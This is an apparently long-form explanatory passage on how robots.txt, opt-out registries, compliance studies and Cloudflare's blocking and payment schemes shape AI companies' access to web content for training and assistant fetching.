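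A developer who obeys robots.txt might therefore collect less reliable news, but it is harder to show that this has happened. The researchers found that outlets with a high factual rating supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl, and 0.26% in the 2025 release. They rightly don't claim that refusals caused the fall. Refusing GPTBot has no effect on FineWeb, which depends on CCBot, and the web changed a good deal in those five years.

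They also tested whether the text had become less educational, using the language model that Hugging Face had used to select educational pages from FineWeb. The share of text that passed the test rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. By that measure, developers have not lost educational text overall, even if they are losing news.

### A list that keeps sending visitors

Many image datasets contain addresses instead of pictures, which makes a late refusal even less effective. CommonPool, which the DataComp research project released in April 2023, lists 12.8 billion image addresses with captions from Common Crawl's archive. Someone who wants to train on it runs a program that requests each picture from the server that stores it. By July 2025 the dataset had more than 2 million downloads.

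*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the 50 domains that stored the most pictures in an English-language sample of CommonPool. The retrieved files covered about 1.13 million pictures. Servers holding 314,000 of these barred CCBot entirely, and servers holding 538,000 barred GPTBot entirely. The program that downloads the pictures does not identify itself as CCBot or GPTBot, so neither rule applies to it. CommonPool's list of links, which came from CCBot's archive, therefore still sends downloaders to sites that have refused CCBot.

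Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners refused CCBot after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That probably explains many cases, but the study did not date the refusals, and some may have come earlier. The researchers checked the robots.txt file of the server that stores each picture, which is often not the site that displays it. If a blog displays a picture from an image host, CCBot can record the picture's address from the blog without visiting the host, which might have refused CCBot years earlier.

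Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found firmer evidence of late refusals in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text that keeps each page's address and collection date. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that refused CCBot access to the same pages by August 2025.

Suppose the example magazine published an illustrated essay in 2018 and kept the picture on its own server. The dates of the crawl and the announcements below are real, but the magazine's decisions are invented.

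| Date | Event | Result for the essay and picture |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | CCBot archives the page. The magazine has no rule against it. | Common Crawl holds the text and the picture's address. C4's makers use the text. |
| April 2023 | DataComp releases CommonPool. | The list includes the picture's address and caption. |
| August 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPTBot, and the magazine refuses it. | GPTBot stays away. The archive, C4 and CommonPool do not change. |
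| September 2023 | Google introduces Google-Extended, and the magazine refuses it. | Googlebot still fetches the page, and Google promises not to train Gemini on it. |
| November 2023 | The magazine refuses CCBot. | Later crawls skip the page. The 2019 copy stays in the archive. |
| July 2025 | A developer downloads C4 and runs CommonPool's downloading program. | The developer gets the essay from C4 and the picture from the magazine's own server. |

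The magazine can still keep the picture from new downloaders by deleting it or moving it to another address. This happens often. When Lee and colleagues tried to download the smallest version of CommonPool, only 9.8 million of its 12.8 million pictures were still available. But deleting the picture also takes it away from readers, and it doesn't remove the copies developers already have. The essay also remains in C4, which contains the text itself.

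Site owners had also objected to scraping in their terms of service. About 60% of the pictures from the 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms prohibit it. These terms are hard to check because CommonPool lists each picture's address but not that of the page that displayed it. A large hosting company's terms are also weak evidence of what the photographers who used it wanted. Lee and colleagues also estimate that 122 million English entries in the full dataset carry a copyright notice, mostly in the image file's metadata. A copyright notice isn't a refusal of training, but it shows a developer that someone claims the work.

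### Asking Common Crawl to delete

The magazine could also ask Common Crawl to remove the 2019 copy. The New York Times sent such a request in July 2023. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive. In November 2023, a Times spokesperson, Charlie Stadtlander, said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied.

Two years later, Reisner (2025) reported in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* that many Times articles were still in Common Crawl's archive. According to PPC Land, Stadtlander then told him that the Times understood Common Crawl had deleted most of the newspaper's content and was working on the rest. That can't be right if no content file has changed since 2016, as the storage logs indicate.

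Reisner wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. Common Crawl called this false. It said it had never described removal as instantaneous or complete, and had made the changes publishers requested "to the extent technically possible", PPC Land reported. Leaving a publisher's pages out of future crawls is a concession, but a publisher that asks for deletion and is told that Common Crawl is complying will naturally think its articles are gone.

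According to Search Engine Land, lawyers complained in the 2026 letter from Digital Content Next that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and only later said that technical costs and delays prevented full removal. The lawyers were reviewing whether those assurances had been inaccurate or misleading.

In September 2025, Common Crawl began publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, saying that many users of its data did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry includes the BBC, The Guardian and the Financial Times, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, covers more than 900 news sites (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

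The registry can reach developers who already hold old copies, which a change to robots.txt alone cannot do, but they still have to check it and decide to delete something. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance demanded that the registry carry a warning against unauthorised use and that Common Crawl's terms ban AI uses. Common Crawl could invoke such a ban against developers, but the archive is free to download and Common Crawl would have to find out who had broken the ban.

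Common Crawl's CCBot has become the crawler that news publishers refuse most often in the IPTC's count, at 41.3%, ahead of GPTBot. Refusing it is reasonable for a publisher that wants to keep its articles from AI companies, but it also keeps them from everyone else who uses Common Crawl's archive. Researchers have cited the archive in more than 10,000 papers, and Longpre and colleagues worry that academics will lose access because of a dispute with commercial developers.

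### Tags, registries and Media Manager

Artists who post their work on other people's websites usually can't edit those sites' robots.txt files the way publishers can edit their own. Several projects tried to give these artists a more direct way to refuse.

DeviantArt, an online gallery, introduced the tags "noai" and "noimageai" in 2022. A site can place them in the code of an individual page, much as Koster proposed for indexing instructions in 1996, or have its server send them with an image. They never became a standard. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found "noai" in the page code of fewer than 0.2% of the sites they examined. A crawler has to fetch a page before it can read a tag in the page's code, and a dataset that records only the image's address omits that tag.

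Another option is to put the refusal inside the image file, so that it goes wherever the file goes. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* points out that someone has to add the refusal to each file, which is impractical for work already online, and that X and Pinterest remove it when people upload the image.

Spawning, a start-up, preferred a central registry. Artists could use its website, Have I Been Trained, to search LAION-5B for their work and mark it as off limits. They needed a tool because, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out, the dataset contains only image addresses, which users must follow to see the pictures.

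By March 2023 the registry had opt-outs for about 80 million artworks, and Stability AI had promised to respect them when training Stable Diffusion 3. But people had entered only about 40,000 of the works individually, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). Although the system was meant for individual artists, the rest of the opt-outs came through companies acting on their behalf, including platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock.

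The registry's public website was under maintenance in April 2026, and the profile *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* notes that the registry works only when developers choose to honour it. Spawning also proposed ai.txt, a file in which a site could state its wishes about training. The IPTC's page on */ai.txt* reports finding the file at four of 502 news publishers.

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced a more ambitious plan: Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether the company could train on them. In a paper for a workshop on AI opt-outs that August, OpenAI (2024) conceded that robots.txt was "an incomplete solution", partly because other people repost creators' work. Media Manager would recognise the work itself by its fingerprint, a compact description that software can match against other copies. An illustrator could refuse once, and the refusal would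 also cover a copy on a stranger's blog. OpenAI aimed to have the tool ready by 2025.

Critics objected to OpenAI's tool before they had seen it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, quoted a musician's complaint that the offer ignored the works OpenAI had already copied. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI models trained on licensed work, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool and that OpenAI would still use it to defend training on their work. Spawning's 40,000 individual entries suggest he was right to expect low take-up.

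OpenAI did not release the tool on time and does not appear to have released it since. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that people familiar with the project said OpenAI had rarely treated it as an important launch. "I don't remember anyone working on it," one former employee said, in a passage quoted on Michael Tsai's blog in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*. OpenAI's last update had come in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025).

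## 2024 to 2026: measuring which AI crawlers obey

Media Manager still had not been released, so robots.txt remained the main way to refuse, and its value depended on whether AI crawlers obeyed it. At first the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Since 2024, researchers have logged crawlers' visits to real websites, built test sites to see which crawlers would break the rules, and asked AI assistants to open pages that robots.txt disallowed. The training crawlers of the largest AI companies mostly obey. User-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User often don't, and some operators argue that these fetchers don't have to.

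### Training crawlers mostly stay out

The university study that found search engine crawlers among the least compliant groups also covered AI crawlers. Kim and colleagues tracked 130 self-identified crawlers for 40 days while making the sites' robots.txt files stricter in steps. The crawlers complied less as the rules tightened.

Operators may have been obeying only when compliance required little of them, as search engines seem to have done for years. A crawler that never reads robots.txt could also produce part of this pattern, because it would break few rules on sites that set few. Kim and colleagues found that AI search crawlers, which build the indexes that assistants search, rarely checked the file.

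For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues built two small websites, one with a wildcard rule that disallowed every crawler and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both from their own web pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025 for crawlers to visit.

Nine AI crawlers visited the site, and seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search feature. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which puzzled the researchers because they hadn't asked ChatGPT to open the site. Another 12 crawlers on their list never visited, so the researchers couldn't determine whether those obey.

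The two sites contained only basic text, images and links, so companies lost almost nothing by not crawling them. A newspaper's archive would be a harder test. But OpenAI and Amazon had no reason to treat two obscure sites with special care, which suggests that their crawlers obey robots.txt by default.

Among the training and search crawlers that visited, every one whose operator had promised to obey robots.txt did so. OpenAI tells site owners that disallowing GPTBot signals that their content should not be used to train its foundation models, and writes on a help page for advertisers that if robots.txt disallows access, "crawling will stop immediately". Anthropic says its bots follow robots.txt, respect Crawl-delay where appropriate and don't try to get past CAPTCHAs. Liu and colleagues found no such promise from ByteDance.

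### Artists who never wrote a rule

Crawlers that obey robots.txt can still collect work from sites that haven't refused them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The test sites suggest they were too pessimistic about the largest companies' training crawlers.

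Of the 38 artists who knew about robots.txt and had a personal website, 27 had not used the file there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American artists' associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists who used it had done so. The researchers tried the controls and found them confusing.

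Squarespace offered a simpler option, a button that adds refusals for ten AI crawler names, but only 17% of the artists on Squarespace had used it. Carbonmade, a smaller service, refused GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers. A crawler that obeys a Carbonmade site's robots.txt file is therefore following the company's default, which the artist may not know about.

Lack of awareness and clumsy tools partly explain the gap between the 17% who pressed the button and the much larger share who said they would refuse, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The gap may also reflect who answered the survey. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. Of the 169 respondents who had taken some action against AI, 71% used Glaze, a tool that alters images to make an artist's style harder for a model to copy. Shawn Shan, one of the study's authors,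 helped create Glaze. Artists reached this way were probably more worried about AI than most. About a third did not consider themselves professionals, although the paper describes the whole group as professional artists.

### Fetching a page because someone asked

OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a fetcher acting for a user. OpenAI used to tell site owners that its robots.txt controls covered ChatGPT-User as well as its crawlers. It removed that wording in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now writes that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because users initiate these visits.

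Perplexity uses PerplexityBot to build its index and Perplexity-User to open pages for users. It says that robots.txt generally doesn't apply to Perplexity-User, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages when users ask.

The argument for exempting user-triggered fetches from robots.txt rests on a comparison with browsers. When a reader clicks a link, the browser opens the page without checking robots.txt, and nobody thinks it should check. An assistant that opens the same page for the same reader is arguably doing the same job. The standard is also written for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and has no rule for user-triggered fetches.

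Publishers can answer that software reads the page, while the person sees only what the assistant makes of it, without the magazine's adverts or subscription offers. The comparison with a browser also looks weaker because *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok, keep pages they have fetched for one person and use them to answer other people's questions. The paper also cites research in which a single question set off 10 to 40 fetches, and the person asking can hardly have chosen that many pages.

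### Conflicting tests of ChatGPT-User

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on their closed test sites. Both read robots.txt and stopped. Meta's assistant did not use Meta-ExternalFetcher, the name Meta documents for this purpose, so a robots.txt rule refusing only that name would not have applied to it.

The researchers also tried the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store, many of which fetch pages with software run by other companies. They identified 23 such fetchers. Only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. Of the other two, one usually skipped the file and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, which suggests that its programmers meant to check it. A ChatGPT user could therefore use an app to reach a page that ChatGPT's own fetcher would have refused to open.

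Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, got a different result when they tested ChatGPT-User. They set up a server, disallowed one directory in robots.txt and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside it. On 28 March 2025, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the disallowed page. OpenAI was still promising that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, so this broke its own policy. It may have been a software fault, with the second request sent before the reply to the first had been read. The test recorded only one visit to one server, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

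Cui and colleagues had also tried a less direct test in May 2024. They chose five websites that refused ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes, and asked ChatGPT 20 questions about each, mostly about current prices and rankings. ChatGPT answered between 36% and 60% of each site's questions correctly, and they concluded that ChatGPT-User had opened the pages.

That conclusion is less secure than the one drawn from the server log, because other websites also repeat film rankings and prices. Results from one of the five sites, a shop selling security cameras, support it somewhat. ChatGPT got 60% of the answers right and Perplexity 56%, while the assistants from Cohere and You.com, which the shop also refused, got none. If the prices had been easy to find elsewhere, those two should have got a few right.

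### Cloudflare accuses Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler to reach sites that had refused its declared ones. Cloudflare said that after customers complained, it registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to disallow all crawlers. When its staff asked Perplexity about these domains, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their contents.

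Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 million to 6 million requests a day across its network, on top of 20 million to 25 million from Perplexity's declared ones. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT and reported that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling, which Liu and colleagues had also found.

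Perplexity replied that the requests Cloudflare had attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. It said that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase itself. It accused Cloudflare of wanting publicity and obscuring its methods. It also argued that its assistant should not be treated as a crawler, because the assistant fetches a page only to answer a user's request and does not store it for training.

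Perplexity may be right about the volume of traffic, and Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted bots, had an interest in reporting a large number. The test domains matter more. They had no readers and no search listings, and misattributed traffic elsewhere on Cloudflare's network does not explain how Perplexity learned what their pages contained. If BrowserBase fetched those pages on Perplexity's behalf, the sites' refusal still had no effect.

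The argument about user requests also gives a reason only for Perplexity-User to open a page despite robots.txt. It doesn't explain why Perplexity didn't send every such request under that name, which would have let the site's operator decide whether to block the request.

### Two tests with secret codes

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, a small, undated test, compared 12 assistants on a single website. Each assistant got its own two secret addresses, one allowed by robots.txt and one disallowed. Each page contained a unique code, and the tester asked the assistant to summarise the page and report the code. An assistant that returned the right code must have obtained the page. Nobody else knew the addresses, so the tester could match each request in the server log to one assistant.

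Chen and colleagues used similar codes on two of their own websites between September and November 2026. They sent most of their questions through the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs. Their robots.txt files allowed everything, so they could see whether a fetcher requested the file but not whether it would have broken a rule.

| Assistant | Operator's position on user-triggered fetches | Disallowed page, Search Engine World | Request for robots.txt, Chen and colleagues |
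|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Obeys robots.txt | Left alone | About once an hour while in use |
| ChatGPT | Rules may not apply | Left alone | None seen |
| Perplexity | Rules generally don't apply | Left alone | Not in the main test |
| Gemini | Protocol doesn't apply | Fetched | No usable result |
| Grok | None stated | Fetched | None seen |

Only three of the 12 assistants in Search Engine World's test obeyed. Those that fetched the disallowed page included Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral's assistant and four Chinese assistants. The test was a single round of questions typed by hand, and a second round might have given a different count.

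Claude-User is the only fetcher in the table whose operator promises to obey robots.txt, and the results of both tests are consistent with that promise. Chen and colleagues found that it had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. A new refusal should therefore reach it within about an hour, well inside the day that the standard allows.

The results for ChatGPT are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have changed its software between the two tests, or the API may behave differently from the app. ChatGPT-User may instead rely on a copy of robots.txt collected by another OpenAI crawler, which would let it avoid disallowed pages without requesting the file itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI does not honour robots.txt. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because the robots.txt files on their test sites did not disallow anything. But their finding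 fits OpenAI's own documentation and figures from working news sites.

### Figures from companies that sell to publishers

The figures from news sites come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring to publishers and helps them license their content to AI companies. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached addresses those sites had disallowed. This account leaves unclear whether the 15% refers to programs or their visits.

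ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused them by name. Of the three, ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites, but more sites had refused it than any other fetcher, so it had more opportunities to break a rule. Only 9% of European sites refused Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. A fetcher that few sites refuse may have a low count of breaches only because few operators have heard of it.

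TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whether or not the fetcher's operator promised to obey robots.txt. That makes sense from the publisher's side, since the fetcher ignored a clear rule. But the total combines broken promises with visits by fetchers whose operators openly claim an exemption. It may also include a few visits by fetchers using a day-old copy of robots.txt, which the standard allows.

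The European figure and TollBit's earlier ones measure different things, so the apparent improvement may not be real. Digiday reported that 30% of all AI bot scrapes bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2025. That figure covered training and search crawlers as well as page fetchers, and was not limited to Europe. For ChatGPT-User alone, 42% of scrapes reached content on sites that had explicitly blocked it.

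TollBit also found that AI bots ignored the median European site's refusals nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Its sample had 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin suggested that AI companies want text in more languages. That might explain why bots visit European sites more often, but it explains less well why they ignore refusals there. The mix of publishers that use TollBit may also contribute to the gap. Cloudflare and DataDome, another company that sells bot blocking, did not see the same regional gap in scraping in their own data.

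ScalePost, which sells services that track how AI systems use a client's pages, counted roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to more than 50 publisher properties. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that only 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt. This low share does not necessarily mean that the crawlers rarely check the rules.

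But a crawler doesn't need to check robots.txt before every page. Suppose one makes 10,000 requests a day to the example magazine and downloads robots.txt once each morning, as the standard allows. Robots.txt checks would then make up 0.01% of its requests, a fifteenth of ScalePost's figure, even if the crawler never requests a disallowed page.

ScalePost's totals suggest that AI crawlers check robots.txt often. Of 1 billion requests, 0.15% were for robots.txt, which is 1.5 million, or 50,000 a day. Divided among 50 properties, that is about 1,000 a day per property from only four companies. A property may include several sites with separate files, however, and the average could hide a crawler that never requests the file.

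A high percentage wouldn't prove obedience either. When ChatGPT-User visited the server run by Cui and colleagues, it requested robots.txt once and the disallowed page once. That visit scores 50% on ScalePost's measure, even though the crawler broke the rule. Measuring compliance requires comparing the pages a crawler fetched with the rules that applied at the time.

### What a server log leaves out

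A server log records whatever name a visitor gives, and some AI crawlers disguise themselves. Chen and colleagues recognised xAI's fetcher, which sent a median of six requests per question, only because each address they gave out contained a tag. An ordinary site has no such secret addresses to catch disguised crawlers. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) warns that the newest AI browsers are indistinguishable from human visitors in site logs.

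Studies that sort visitors by name probably make AI crawlers look more obedient than they are. In Search Engine World's test, four of the twelve assistants identified themselves clearly, and three of those four obeyed. None of the other eight obeyed. Kim and colleagues followed 130 crawlers that had all declared themselves, so the study's compliance rates for named crawlers don't cover those that hide their identity.

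False names can also make a company look worse than it is. If an impostor calls itself GPTBot and ignores robots.txt, a careless reader of the log will blame OpenAI. Checking the visitor's IP address would expose the impostor, but Liu and colleagues found that Anthropic published no list of addresses, which made ClaudeBot harder to verify.

A developer can also get a page without sending a crawler to the site. In Search Engine World's test, Microsoft's Copilot got the disallowed page through Diffbot, a company that collects web pages for others. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, pointed out that the AI companies backing a shared training opt-out had not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, Abu-Fadel reported.

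Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which robots.txt files had conflicting rules for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and an AI developer's own crawler. Some of these sites made the same mistake as the example magazine and refused the developer but not Common Crawl. The researchers also got models to reproduce sentences from sites that refuse the model developers' crawlers, but acknowledged that the text might have come from resellers or licensing deals.

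The magazine's log also doesn't record visits to an aggregator's copy of its essay, where a developer could still find the text. Similarly, Cloudflare found that when it blocked Perplexity's undeclared crawler on its test domains, Perplexity kept answering questions about those domains using other websites, though its answers were less specific.

The log also records nothing after the server sends the page. Because assistants reuse stored pages, a single request from ChatGPT-User may supply one answer or thousands. Chen and colleagues found that after they changed a page, answers could keep using the old version for about 30 minutes with OpenAI and for a day or more with Anthropic and xAI. They did not test what happens when a site adds a refusal after a fetch, but a service that answers from a stored copy without contacting the site would not detect the new rule.

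The crawler's name also doesn't reliably show how a page will be used. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search, according to PPC Land. OpenAI says it doesn't train directly on what its assistant retrieves, but Liu and colleagues point out that a company could take in quoted web text by training on users' conversations. If ChatGPT quotes the magazine's essay to a reader and OpenAI later trains on that conversation, the magazine's log will contain one visit from ChatGPT-User and none from GPTBot.

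## 2025 and 2026: websites move from requests to blocking and payment

A web server can refuse to send pages to a crawler that ignores robots.txt, provided it can tell the crawler from a human reader. Few magazines have the staff to do this well, so many leave it to the company that already carries their traffic, often Cloudflare.

When a site joins Cloudflare, its operator points the site's domain name at Cloudflare's servers, so a crawler's request for the example magazine's essay reaches Cloudflare first. Cloudflare compares the crawler's name, IP address and behaviour with its records of known bots. It then either passes the request to the site or returns the status code 403, "Forbidden", instead of the page. OpenAI decides whether GPTBot respects the magazine's refusal in robots.txt, but a crawler that Cloudflare blocks has to disguise itself to get through, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity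 of doing. Courts would have to decide whether such disguise is unlawful.

Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025. Until then, crawlers could access a site unless its owner chose to block them, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Tobitt (2025) reported in *UK and US publishers back move to block AI scrapers by default* that more than a dozen media companies backed the change, including the Associated Press and Condé Nast.

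That default lasted about a year. In August 2026, Jin-Hee Lee of Cloudflare announced in *Say it once* that new customers would start with no blocks unless they said they made money from adverts, in which case they would start with a refusal of training. Lee explained that an online sofa shop, for example, may want AI companies to train on its pages so that chatbots recommend its products.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search. If Cloudflare handles a fifth of websites, its training blocks cover roughly 3% of all websites.

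### Signed requests

Blocking by name fails if anyone can borrow the name, and a fake Googlebot takes half a minute to set up. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare has adopted, lets a crawler prove its identity with cryptography. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The crawler's operator generates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
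2. The operator registers that address and the crawler's name with Cloudflare.
3. The crawler uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the domain it is visiting and carries an expiry time.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key. Only someone with the private key could have produced it.

An impostor who copied a signature could not use it on another domain, and in Cloudflare's example the signature expires after an hour. But a signature proves only who sent the request and does not limit what the sender does with the page. A scraper that wants to pass for a human reader will not sign its requests.

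Cloudflare requires crawlers that pay for pages to sign their requests, but signing is voluntary elsewhere. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for the user, while sites can still recognise Googlebot by the IP addresses Google publishes.

Cloudflare also gives "Verified" status to bots whose operators identify them honestly and don't abuse their access. In *Your site, your rules* (July 2026), Cloudflare employees Lee and Becker wrote that a bot caught abusing a site's stated preferences would lose that status and its access. They called losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". This is a real penalty that Cloudflare can impose without a court, but Cloudflare also writes the rules, judges the breaches and sells the protection.

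Site operators can gather some evidence themselves. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes a page that lists each crawler that requested a disallowed path, which rule it broke and how many times.

### Charging for a page

In July 2025 Cloudflare also offered publishers a way to charge crawlers, called pay per crawl. It used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which had existed since the web's early years but was rarely used. A site's operator sets one price for the whole site and chooses whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it.

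Suppose the magazine charges one cent a page and a registered crawler wants the essay:

1. The crawler sends a signed request for /essays/rain.html.
2. Cloudflare replies with code 402 and the line `crawler-price: USD 0.01`, but no essay.
3. If the crawler's operator has set a budget that covers the price, the crawler repeats the request with `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`.
4. Cloudflare checks the request and sends the essay with code 200 and the line `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`.
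5. Cloudflare later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the magazine.

A crawler can skip the first exchange by including `crawler-max-price: USD 0.05` in its initial request, which offers to pay up to five cents. It pays only the magazine's price of one cent. If the magazine charged ten cents, the crawler would receive a 402 response. In December 2025, Cloudflare began requiring the crawler's signature to cover the price line, which prevents tampering, and gave verified crawlers a list of the sites that charge (Cloudflare, 2025).

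A charge blocks any crawler that has no billing account. For a crawler that pays, the charge covers one fetch, and the price is the same whether the operator wants the page for a search index or a training run. *Introducing pay per crawl* left open how to license those uses separately. Each payment leaves a dated record of who took which page, which most training data lacks.

Pay per crawl began as a private beta, and Cloudflare soon shifted its attention to a different model, Pay Per Use. On 30 September 2026, it opened a beta in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare handles the billing (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). The first partners were Ceramic.ai and You.com (Constantin, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, 2026), neither of which is among the largest AI developers.

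Pay per use is fairer than pay per crawl in one respect, because an AI company can fetch a page once and use it in many answers. But it is harder to enforce, because the company already has the page and the publisher depends on the company's count of those uses. Under pay per crawl, Cloudflare can withhold the page until the crawler agrees to pay.

Charging by request continues in Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, which is designed to let sites charge for a page or dataset in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Cloudflare opened a waiting list in July (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reported that the product was in closed beta in October.

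Cloudflare's chief executive said in November that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, so that its crawler can avoid unnecessary visits (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* describes a programme of this kind as limited to search, with no content shared and nothing used to train foundation models, so it is not a market in training data.

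### Writing the terms into the file

Other projects kept robots.txt voluntary but let publishers state more preferences in it. Cloudflare launched Content Signals in September 2025 with three labels: `search`, `ai-input` (which covers grounding), and `ai-train`. A site can set each label to yes or no, or omit it to express no preference. Tremante and Romm (2025) submitted the definitions to the IETF as *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, a draft that expired in April 2026.

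In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth label, `use`, for what a crawler's operator may keep and show to others. Its strictest value, `immediate`, allows no storage. `reference` allows indexing, excerpts and links, and `full` allows summaries and reproduction.

Millions of sites carry the signals because Cloudflare adds them to the robots.txt files it manages. Its standard line is `search=yes,ai-train=no`, now followed by `use=reference`. It omits `ai-input`, so most of these sites have probably never stated a preference specifically about grounding. The line is in the wildcard group. In Cloudflare's sample file, separate groups block GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and several others from the whole site, so the signal is mainly for crawlers that the file doesn't name. If those crawlers ignore it, the only penalty is the possible loss of Verified status.

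Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds payment terms. A coalition that included Reddit, Yahoo and the magazine publisher People Inc. backed it at its launch in September 2025. A `License:` line in robots.txt gives the address of a second file, which lists the permitted uses and the terms for each, such as free use, a required credit, or a fee per crawl or per answer. A companion organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate on behalf of many publishers, as collecting societies do for musicians.

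More than 1,500 organisations supported RSL when version 1.0 appeared in December 2025. Most were publishers and technology suppliers, and no major AI developer had signed up. An RSL file can't make a crawler pay, so publishers need an intermediary to block crawlers that don't have a licence. Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, offered to do this. If a developer doesn't read the file and isn't blocked, the file only publishes the price of a licence, though a publisher could use it in court as evidence that a licence was available.

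### Lists of approved crawlers

By June 2026 Reuters and Time had stopped listing the crawlers they refused and started listing the ones they admitted. The Atlantic and People Inc. had already done the same, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. In robots.txt, such an allowlist looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
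User-agent: Bingbot
Disallow:
```

An allowlist blocks crawlers that the operator has never heard of, so it would have prevented the example magazine's mistake with CCBot. When People Inc. switched to an allowlist, the number of crawler names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000.

Time admits about 70 bots, including some that keep its website running. Reuters considers whether a bot brings licensing income, readers or advertising revenue, or helps the site to function. The bots it admits include those from Amazon, Google, Bing and Yahoo, as well as ChatGPT-User. Reuters said its traffic had not fallen. When People Inc. started blocking bots, it broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that its partners' software checks links before publishing.

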